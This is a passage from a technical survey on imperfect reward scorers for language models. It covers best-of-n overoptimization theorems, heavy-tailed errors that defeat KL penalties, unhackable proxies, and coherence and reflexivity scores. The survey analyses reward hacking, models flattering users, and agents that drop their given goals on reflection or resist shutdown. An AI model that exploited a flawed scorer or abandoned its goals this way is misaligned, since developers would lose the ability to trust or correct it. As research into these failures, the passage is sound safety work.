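Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that curves with a single turning point, like the one in the table, are typical. Their theorem covers selection methods with one strength setting, such as n in best-of-n. They describe each output by its percentile u in the scorer's ranking and impose three conditions. First, increasing the strength must raise the probability of a higher-scoring output relative to a lower-scoring one. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of an output's probability changes with strength must be continuous and increase with u. Third, the true score must be non-negative and have an upper limit.

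Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Its density at percentile u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so going from n₁ to a larger n₂ multiplies the density by (n₂/n₁) × uⁿ²⁻ⁿ¹, with n₂ − n₁ as the exponent, which grows with u. The rate in the second condition is 1/n + log u, which also grows with u. From the three conditions, Khalaf and colleagues conclude that the average true score has at most one turning point as n increases. They identify four possible regimes, according to how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the ranking:

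| Regime | Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Rises with score | Rises with score |
| Rise, then fall | Rises with score | Falls with score |
| Fall, then rise | Falls with score | Rises with score |
| Immediate loss | Falls with score | Falls with score |

The theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" is claimed to prove only that there is at most one turning point. Steady gain is still possible, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable.

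Even the weaker claim is false under the published conditions. Suppose true quality is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. It rises until about the 77th percentile, falls until about the 97th, and rises steeply at the very top. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the average true score is

n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + n/(n+100)

This gives 0.42 for n = 1, 0.55 for n = 4, 0.45 for n = 25 and 0.92 for n = 1,000. The values rise, fall and rise again, although according to the regime table they should rise steadily. The proof is wrong because it applies a classical theorem about sign changes, which requires a fixed function, to a function that varies with n.

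The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. In the rare-flaw example, it changes direction only at the 99.9th percentile, and the curve has one peak. (If quality turns down early enough in the ranking, the peak falls below n = 1, and adding candidates only makes things worse.)

A developer can't confirm that quality changes direction only once without true scores for many outputs, including very high-scoring ones. A scorer with two unrelated faults could easily make it change direction more than once. Averaging results over many prompts can also produce a curve with several peaks, even if each prompt's curve has only one. It is therefore risky to assume after the first decline that no larger n could do better, or that an early rise rules out a later fall.

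### Two verdicts on best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sometimes makes poor use of an imperfect scorer, even with the best choice of n. They consider a single prompt and measure the scorer's quality by its mean squared error, ε², the average of (proxy score − true score)² over the base model's outputs. They define regret as the amount by which the selected output's average true score falls short of an ideal policy's.

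The regret depends on coverage, C, which measures how well the base model covers the ideal policy's outputs. It is the average, over the ideal policy's outputs, of the ideal policy's probability divided by the base model's. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, and the base model writes that answer 2% of the time, C is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below about √C × ε. For best-of-n, leaving out constant factors, they prove an upper limit of

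R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

where R is the highest possible score. The first term falls with n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises with n, because a larger sample also gives the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. In the rare-flaw case, suppose the scorer gives flawed outputs a 1 when their true score is 0, and makes no other errors. Then ε² = 0.001, and at n = 1,000 the second term equals 1, the whole range of the score.

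Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a regret that shrinks as ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which no choice of n does better, even though the best method's regret shrinks in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n falls short because n determines both how many good candidates the program finds and how heavily it relies on the scorer.

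Their alternative separates the two jobs by replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (p(y)/p₀(y) − 1)² over the base model's outputs. The best distribution is then

p(y) = p₀(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/b)

where c is the cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor grows in a straight line above the cut-off. With b = 1, an output 10 points above it gets 10 times the factor of an output 1 point above it. The exponential formula would give it about 8,100 times the factor.

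The program draws n candidates to estimate c, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and b is 0.1, the factor can't exceed 11, so the probability of the flaw can't rise from its base of 1 in 1,000 to more than 1.1%, however many candidates the program draws. With a suitable b, the regret is within a constant multiple of the best possible. But the right b depends on ε and C, and a developer may not know either value.

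Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable verdict. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected output is truly better than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misorders two outputs from the base model, again giving ties partial weight. If this pairwise error is e, the shortfall in win rate for best-of-n is at most, up to a constant,

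n × e × log(1/e) + D

D is the total amount by which the ideal policy's probabilities exceed m times the base model's, where m = n/log(1/e). For example, if the ideal policy always gives an answer that the base model gives 2% of the time, D is 0.68 when m = 16 and zero once m reaches 50.

Sriraman and Block also prove a lower limit for every selection method, and best-of-n with the right n matches it up to a logarithmic factor. But they don't find best-of-n safe at large n, because the first term keeps growing. To fix this, they propose choosing at random from the top-scoring 1/m of candidates, with m fixed. For m = 50 and n = 1,000, the program picks one of the top 20. The one-in-1,000 flaw then appears in about 5% of answers, compared with 63% under best-of-1,000.

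The two papers' results differ because they define loss and scorer accuracy differently. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a true score of 100 and all the others score between 0 and 1. Using a scorer that fails to identify the 100-point outputs lowers the average true score by about 99 points, compared with a policy that always returns one. It barely lowers the win rate, because the best of the other outputs wins 99.9% of its comparisons. Huang and colleagues' lower bound relies on rare outputs with large score differences, and Sriraman and Block point out that these hardly affect win rate.

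Sriraman and Block argue that their measures are closer to practice, because reward models learn from comparisons and best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. They prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own method on win rate, and note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed it in the earlier paper's experiments. If every answer is either right or wrong, expected score and win rate are equivalent, and the two analyses agree.

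Win rate is a reasonable measure for choosing between two acceptable summaries, but it seems a poor one for medical advice, because a fatal error and a clumsy sentence each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block prove that a low pairwise error can't guarantee a high average true score. Both analyses require a scorer that is accurate on the base model's own outputs for the given prompt, and the best n depends on quantities that differ from prompt to prompt. Using a single n for all prompts, the simplest way to run best-of-n, therefore doesn't get the full benefit of either optimality result.

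### How much improvement the comparisons can support

The proofs so far take the scorer's error as given. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much a policy can gain if everything it knows about quality comes from a limited number of comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The gain is the policy's average true score minus the base model's. Here σ is the standard deviation of true scores among possible responses, K is the largest KL divergence, in nats, that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. The model uses p as a proxy for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another.

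If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, then log(1 + 2pM) = log 2,001 = 7.6. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17, which is smaller, so the gain is at most √6.35 = 2.52. A perfect scorer choosing among 64 normally distributed candidates would gain 2.34. With K = 10, 7.6 is the smaller number, so the gain is at most √15.2 = 3.90. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this bound only to 4.45.

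The proof combines two limits on the gain. First, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). The second limit comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about any others. At best, it can pick the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws, and that maximum averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

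Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, in which they compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses and select the one that does best. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They report that a formula of this kind closely fits their measurements, which used a large reward model as the ground truth.

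In the proof's model, true scores are independent and normally distributed. One summary's score therefore gives no information about the score of a nearly identical summary, whereas a real reward model generalizes from one text to similar ones. The model's base policy also samples without regard to quality, while a trained assistant is already more likely to produce better answers. These differences make it hard to estimate p for a real system or to use the bound as a literal ceiling.

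The comparisons in the model are also truthful on average, even when individual labels are noisy, so the model excludes labelers who consistently prefer confident errors. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show when further optimization starts to reduce the true score.

### When a KL penalty fails to protect

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail to limit the damage from a flawed score when the score's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

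Suppose the chance that a base model's output has a proxy score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such scores 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy score by about 15 points. Its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.15 nats, roughly 0.01 × log(10⁷). A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

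Raising the threshold further lets the policy reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence. Its true score stays close to the base model's if true scores are not also heavy-tailed, because nearly all its outputs are unchanged. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same approach requires about 10 nats for a gain of 10 points, and raising the threshold further does not reduce that amount.

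Kwa and colleagues extend the result beyond KL penalties to a program that accepts only outputs with a proxy score above some threshold. If the noise is independent of quality but has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true score, the average true score of the accepted outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because almost all the highest scores then come from large errors. With normal noise, as in the first example of this section, stricter selection would keep improving the true score. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

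A KL penalty can protect the true score if the errors are independent of quality and if errors and quality both have thin tails, as normal distributions do. With the normal noise from the first example, the reweighted distribution has an average true score of 1/b, which grows without limit as the developer lowers b toward zero.

Thin tails are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true score is normal, but the scorer makes errors only for outputs with true scores between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every quality level. As the threshold rises, the accepted outputs come almost entirely from this middle band, since its errors can produce higher proxy scores than genuine quality does. The average true score therefore stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it is 1, because an output at the top of the band needs a smaller error to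 pass.)

Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. This suggests thin tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the finding is about the reward model's scores rather than its errors. A model with a limited input length also has a highest possible score, so its tail can be heavy only approximately.

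If the tails are thin, something else must explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* still found true scores falling under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the scorer's errors depend on the quality of the output. They also acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the harmful policies exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the scores, but the cap can introduce another error. For example, if a trading program's reward stops rising above a certain profit and stops falling below a certain loss, the program is penalized no more for ruin than for that loss.

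### Scores that can never mislead

A developer might hope to avoid these problems with a score that is incomplete but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property precisely. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy score than another but a lower average true score. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true score.

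In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because it ignores some differences between plans but never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

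That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, for a true score of 2 and a proxy score of 1. Another policy always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, for a score of 1.5 on both measures. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the developer considers all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true score does. The argument is simplest for policies that may choose a plan at random at the start. If a proxy is unhackable and doesn't score all policies equally, some policy is best by both scores and another is worst by both. Mixing these two policies in varying proportions produces every true score and every proxy score in between.

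Any other policy has the same true score as a mixture and the same proxy score as a mixture. If these two mixtures have different proportions, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. For an unhackable proxy, the proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, so both measures rank policies in the same order. The same conclusion holds among policies with nearly the best proxy score and among policies that are only slightly random.

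For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues present a proof that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, for example, and a proxy that ranks one policy above the other must either agree with the true score or reverse it.

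It is unclear which result applies to a language model. Language models choose outputs at random, which suggests the negative result, but that proof requires a set of policies that includes every small variation of some policy. A network with a fixed number of weights may not meet this requirement, because it can produce only a small part of all possible distributions over text. A developer choosing among best-of-n programs with n from 1 to 1,000 has a finite set of policies. An unhackable proxy could exist for that set, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one without knowing the true score.

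The definition is also very strict, because a single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never encounter it. For instance, a dishwashing robot's score doesn't reward solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be, and suggest weighting each misordered pair by the chance that training encounters it, which would require assumptions about the path training takes.

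## Why coherence and reflexivity are hard to specify as a score

The proofs about imperfect scorers assume that every output has a true score, even if nobody can observe it. For some qualities, it is unclear what that score would be. A coherence score measures how well a model's outputs agree with one another or with a set of principles. A reflexivity score measures whether a model still endorses an output after examining it and the reasons for it. Several formulas fit each description, and they can rank different candidates highest.

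### Agreement within a text and between samples

In the narrowest sense, a text is coherent if it does not contradict itself. A program could show every pair of sentences to a judge model and subtract a point for each pair it calls contradictory. This misses contradictions that appear only when three sentences are read together. "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. Checking every subset of sentences would catch this, but a text of 30 sentences has about a billion subsets. The pairwise score also favors short answers, which have fewer pairs, and penalizes an answer that starts with a mistake and then corrects it.

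A program can also take many answers to the same prompt, group those that mean the same thing, and score each answer by its group's share of the total. If 90 of 100 answers repeat a popular misconception, each of them scores 0.9 and the correct answers score 0.1. Good answers to open questions can also score low. If a question has seven equally good answers and the model writes each equally often, each scores only 1/7.

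This score adds no information to the base model's own probabilities. If r(y) is the logarithm of p₀(y), the reweighting formula gives

p(y) is proportional to p₀(y)^(1 + 1/b)

At b = 1, the formula squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so if there are two possible answers and one has a 60% probability, its probability rises to 69%. This helps in arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ from each other and right ones match, but it does harm where the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

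### Agreement between an answer and the model's verdict on it

One model can both write an answer (as a generator) and judge it (as a validator). It has some probability of writing y when asked a question, and some probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether y is correct. A naive consistency score requires the two probabilities to rise and fall together.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the naive score fails. A good validator accepts both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but a good generator writes "heart attack" far more often. Similarly, oganesson is a noble gas, but hardly anyone asked for an example would name it. A correct but unusual answer like these counts as an inconsistency under the naive score, and training to remove the inconsistency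 could teach the validator to reject the answer. Generic text causes the opposite error. When the prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, a short email with too few got a higher generator score than one that followed the instruction.

Their correction comes from a model of a rational agent that is unsure which answers are valid. Let p_V(y) be the agent's probability that y is valid. Asked for a correct answer, the agent only picks answers it considers valid, so its chance of giving y is

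p_G(y) = p_V(y) × (average chance of picking y when y is valid)

Asked for an incorrect answer, it only picks answers it considers invalid:

p_W(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × (average chance of picking y when y is invalid)

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

p_V(y)/(1 − p_V(y)) = p_G(y)/p_W(y) × r(y)

where r(y) is the average chance in the second equation divided by the one in the first. If a common word is equally common as a right and as a wrong answer, r(y) is close to 1 and the word's frequency cancels out. The corrected generator score is therefore log p_G(y) − log p_W(y). With invented numbers for the noble gas question:

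| Answer | Chance when asked for a noble gas | Chance when asked for an element that is not one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 40% | 0.4% | 100 |
| Oganesson | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Hydrogen | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

The raw generator score puts hydrogen ten times above oganesson. After the correction, the two noble gases tie and hydrogen comes last.

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r(y) is close to 1, but acknowledge that they cannot estimate it even in simple cases. In this example it is probably not close to 1. There are 118 known elements, so an agent that chose evenly within each group would pick a given noble gas with probability 1/7 and a given other element with probability 1/111, which makes r about 0.06. A low r does no harm if it is the same for every answer, because the method only compares answers to the same prompt and a shared factor does not change their order. The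 correction goes wrong when r differs between answers. For example, if a model asked for a wrong answer nearly always outputs "iron", it almost never outputs "nitrogen", so nitrogen's ratio comes out too high even though nitrogen is also wrong.

The training method, FLORA, adjusts a model until its corrected generator scores rank answers in the same order as its validator does. One version subtracts log p_W, where p_W is the answer's probability when the model is prompted for a wrong answer. The other subtracts the answer's log-probability with no prompt. On an instruction-following test with only 20 prompts, the no-prompt version raised, from 78% to 85% for one model, the chance that a correct response from the test set outranked an incorrect one. The log p_W version, which follows directly from the theorem, lowered it to 61%, perhaps because models have little practice at giving wrong answers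 on request.

Better ranking does not always mean better agreement. On programming problems, simply applying the no-prompt correction, without training, raised the chance of a correct ranking from 66% to 73%, but the correlation between generator and validator fell from 0.34 to 0.22. (The paper's text states that both corrections improved both measures on every task, which its own table contradicts.)

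An agent can fit the equation perfectly and still give false answers. If it believed hydrogen was a noble gas, it would give hydrogen as a correct example, never give it as an incorrect one, and approve it as a validator. Rodriguez and colleagues guard against this by including some labeled answers in training and using only models whose validators could already tell correct from incorrect answers reasonably well.

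### Agreement across many questions

A larger set of answers gives a scorer more to compare. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set with one answer per question as

coherence = sum over n of log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n−1)

where P is the probability that a language model gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. A related score, mutual predictability, uses the probability of each answer given all the others, both earlier and later.

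In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% are split evenly among four pairs of sauces without mayonnaise. For each food, mayonnaise is the least popular of three options, at 30% against 35% for each of the others. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a score of log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, against −2.51 for each of the other pairs.

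The two scores can give opposite rankings. Suppose instead that only one person in 1,000 has mayonnaise on both foods, and nobody has it on just one. Each mayonnaise answer then predicts the other with certainty, so the pair gets the highest possible mutual predictability, 0, while the common pairs get −2. The mayonnaise pair's coherence score is about −10, while the common pairs still score −2. Mutual predictability therefore favors any set of beliefs that fully predict one another, however improbable the set is as a whole. Qiu and colleagues mention that some philosophers have raised the same worry about beliefs that support one another.

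Both scores also respond to regularities unrelated to truth, such as style. In a lightly cherry-picked demonstration by Qiu and colleagues, repeated rewriting for coherence made a model's science answers resemble its replies to upset users, with photosynthesis described as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

### Fit with written principles

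A developer can avoid relying on the model's other answers by writing down principles. A judge model rates how well an output satisfies each one, and the program adds up the ratings. The score will be wrong if the principles are wrong. If the only principle is that whatever a majority decides is just, an output defending a popular ban on a minority religion gets full marks.

According to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025), the philosopher John Rawls held that majority rule, however plausible it may seem as a principle of justice, has to give way when it conflicts with our firm judgment that people have a right to freedom of conscience. When a score measures fit with fixed principles, the principle can't give way, so the judgment is marked down instead.

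In Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium, a person starts with considered judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two agree. Norman Daniels later called this the narrow version. His wide version also requires the judgments and principles to fit background theories, such as an account of what persons are or how societies work.

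### Coherent and false

The main objection to all these scores is that a set of outputs can be coherent but false or harmful. The chapters of a well-plotted novel are consistent and help predict one another, but the events never happened. Philosophers have long raised this objection to coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs rather than by resting on a secure foundation.

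In ethics, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt argued that reflective equilibrium may do no more than organize people's prejudices. A society that despises one caste could find principles that match its judgments perfectly. Defenders reply that the method first excludes judgments made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest, and that the wide version tests the rest against background theories supported by largely independent evidence. For example, if psychologists show that people's judgments about a case change with its wording, that is a reason to trust those judgments less.

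This independence requirement would be hard for an automated scorer to meet. If one language model supplies the judgments, principles and background theories, all three come from the same training text. A prejudice in that text could appear in all three, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

Critics also object that different people could reach different equilibria. Brophy answers that we can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by explanatory power, scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. That seems reasonable for human debate, but a developer would then need a score for each of those qualities and a weight for each score.

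Checking for coherence can also reveal a conflict without showing how to resolve it. Qiu and colleagues argue that people have almost always exposed wrong ideologies by finding that they conflict with new observations or ideas, as slavery did with the idea of universal human rights. But defenders of slavery could remove that conflict without giving up their false belief by denying that enslaved people had those rights, and many did.

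### A proof about consistency and truth

The objection has a mathematical counterpart. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes a way to find what a model knows without any labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", a program makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize

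(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the second penalizes a probe that gives both texts a probability of 0.5. The method relies on the claim that few features other than truth satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy these conditions equally well. Suppose a rule h assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. For a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0, so no probe can do better. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such assignments, or about 10³⁰, and all of them are optimal even though only one gives the right answer to every question.

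The paper's second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Replacing p₊ with 1 − p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₋ on any chosen questions reverses the probe's answers to them. The first term of the loss, (p₊ + p₋ − 1)², does not change. The second term also stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, as it does in a corrected version of the formula. Any probe can therefore be turned into one with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

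The theorems prove that these misleading probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can represent them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the network's activity. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the prominent feature was sometimes a random word or the opinion of a fictional character. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, later found similar failures on more realistic data. One method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

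Stricter conditions, such as logical relations between questions, would exclude the letter-counting rule, but Farquhar and colleagues expect other false features to survive. To predict text on the internet, a language model needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs also obey most rules of consistency, so a consistency score may be unable to distinguish them from the model's own knowledge. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but adding more consistency rules would not obviously solve the problem.

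### Coherence as the shortest description

Qiu and colleagues answer that coherence is more than the absence of contradiction. The 10³⁰ assignments get the same score under the probe's formula, but a language model trained on a vast amount of text gives them very different probabilities. Their coherence score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives an assignment. The negative of this score is the description length, the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model's predictions. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and each of the others takes 2.51.

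Preferring short descriptions is a standard form of regularization, a bias towards simple hypotheses that stops a learner from fitting accidents in its data. Qiu and colleagues apply it to a set of questions of which N, drawn at random, have correct labels. They choose the set of answers that maximizes its accuracy on the labeled questions minus a penalty that grows with its description length. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the chosen answers have an accuracy over the whole set of at least

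1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N)

where L is the description length of the true answers. The guarantee is strong if the model already finds the true answers easy to predict and there are many labels.

Suppose there are 5,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 of them have labels, and δ is 5%. If the true answers take 50 bits to encode, the guaranteed accuracy is 54%, barely better than guessing. At 247 bits, it drops to zero. Over 5,000 questions, 247 bits means the model gives each correct answer a probability of about 97% on (geometric) average when shown the correct answers before it. If the average is any lower, the theorem guarantees nothing. Actual accuracy could be much higher than the bound, but a useful guarantee requires labels and a model that already knows a lot.

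A further theorem supports the claim that coherence is optimal. Among regularizers that measure description length under a prior over sets of answers, the best one uses the prior with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to that distribution.

Optimal here means only that this prior gives the highest lower bound on accuracy. Qiu and colleagues warn that a method can have the best bound without being the best in practice, and they have not compared coherence with other regularizers. The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length. If the answers take 50 bits to describe, δ has to be far below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so the result concerns extremely unlikely outcomes. The definition of coherence also assumes that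 the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is true of an ideal Bayesian learner but only roughly true of a language model, and nobody has proved a limit on the error.

The weakest step seems to be applying the theorem to pretrained models. Pretraining teaches a model what people write, while the theorem requires a model of correct answers. These are nearly the same for the boiling point of water, but they differ for common misconceptions and contested moral questions, where a larger sample of human writing isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

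Qiu and colleagues accept that maximizing coherence can select a false set of answers if the prior is poor. They require the true set to be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior. Without labels, that condition is too weak to ensure that the most coherent set is the true one. Suppose the model gives the true set a probability of 30%, one popular false set 40%, and 300 other sets 0.1% each. The true set's coherence is −1.7, above the average of −4.0 for sets drawn from the model, but the popular false set scores −1.3, so maximizing coherence selects it.

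Qiu and colleagues say the method amplifies a truthful tendency rather than creating one, so their reply to the philosophical objection works where the language model is already close to the truth. Coherence can then extend what the model knows to questions it would at first have answered wrongly.

Coherence offers less protection against harm than against inaccuracy, because instructions for defrauding pensioners can be both accurate and coherent. One proposal is to measure coherence with a model trained to behave well, which would assign harmful answers lower probability. The score then depends on whether that model is the right standard. The proposal's proponents acknowledge that, under strong optimization, even a small difference between the chosen standard and the intended one can do unlimited damage to alignment.

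### Why endorsing an answer proves little

A program can compute a reflexivity score by showing a model its own answer and the reasons for it, asking the model to examine them, and recording the probability that it stands by the answer. Suppose an author shows three models a dull manuscript. The first criticizes it, and on reflection stands by the criticism because the author needs to know. The second praises it, and stands by the praise because the author wanted encouragement. The third praises it, but on reflection concludes that it was flattering the author and withdraws the praise. The first two get full marks and the third gets a low score, even though the third reflected better than the second.

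A standard is a fixed point of reflection if a model that holds it still endorses it after reflecting. There can be many such standards, and the one a model reaches may depend on where it starts. For example, let c be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a model puts on candor as opposed to pleasing the user, and suppose each round of reflection changes c to 3c² − 2c³. This leaves the values 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. A model that starts at 0.51 moves towards complete candor, and one that starts at 0.49 moves towards complete flattery. Both end up fully endorsing their own standards, and more reflection makes both more stable, but only the first model gets better.

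*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. The goal of reflective alignment is good behavior that survives the system's examination of its own values, while unreflective alignment requires good behavior only under ordinary conditions, and some amount of reflection might undo it. Unreflective alignment comes in degrees, since a developer can make it hold up under more pressure without claiming that it would survive unlimited reflection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is not designed to produce reflective stability, but it has made models much better behaved.

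Lucassen and colleagues describe how a capable agent might stop behaving well. Such an agent has to notice when a plan is failing and return to the goal behind it. They suggest that it might learn to ask whether replanning from any higher level, using what it now knows, would change its next action. Asking this at every level would eventually lead the agent to reconsider the goal of doing what people ask. If its good behavior depended on never examining that goal, the agent would abandon the goal.

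They reported that larger and more capable models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations showed more of this replanning and less stable preferences. Those models are now far behind the best available, so the trend is a reason to repeat the tests on current systems rather than evidence about them. People only partly fit the pattern, since they often abandon a failing approach to a task but seldom reconsider their careers.

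Scoring reflexivity could undermine unreflective alignment, because to measure whether a model endorses its values, the program has to prompt it to examine them, and that examination might undo the good behavior. If developers train on the score, they reward the model for keeping whatever values it has, including mistaken ones. Stability can also conflict with control. Lucassen and colleagues recall that early research failed to find a goal that was reflectively stable and also left an agent indifferent to being shut down.

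Even endorsement is hard to measure. When Lucassen and colleagues tried to get yes-or-no answers to easy trivia questions from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, accuracy varied surprisingly with the wording of the request, and no wording worked perfectly for both models. Questions about a model's own reasons have no answer key that would reveal such errors.

### Who scores the scorer?

If a reflexivity scorer can be wrong, a developer might add a second scorer to check it and a third to check the second. Three scorers that each miss 10% of flaws will all miss the same flaw only once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model that miss the same flaws. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has a model judge its own judgments, which adds a level of checking but no independent judge.

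The chain has to stop somewhere, or else loop back on itself and have the problem of many fixed points. Human judgment is the natural place to stop when the standard is what people want. But people disagree, as the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study did about summaries, and they cannot reliably assess work they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues raise the second difficulty for any method that needs people to label things that a model knows and they don't. Human judgment seems most useful for choosing standards and for checking cases small enough to examine carefully.

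External checks compare an output with something that neither the model nor its scorer controls, such as a measurement or the result of running a program. Their errors are less likely to match the model's, so they are the best final check where they exist, but they rarely cover everything that matters. Rodriguez and colleagues could label programs by running tests. For instruction-following, they used rules for the parts a program could verify, such as the number of placeholders, and a judge model for the rest. There is no external check for whether advice is kind or a compromise is fair.

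Some developers train models to criticize and revise their outputs according to a written constitution. Fixed principles make the standard public and prevent a model from changing it to suit its answers. Brophy notes that the principles still need interpretation, and compares this to the work of the US Supreme Court. A judge model can therefore still make errors by misinterpreting a word such as "harmful". Errors in the principles themselves remain until someone rewrites them.

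Brophy therefore wants the principles to be revisable when they conflict with firm judgments or well-supported theories. This would help in the case of majority rule, but it is risky if the model makes the revisions and its score measures how well its answers fit the principles. The easiest way to raise that score is to weaken any principle that the answers violate. Revisions would need approval from people, or evidence from outside the model, before they took effect.

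## Experiments that measure the damage against a known true score

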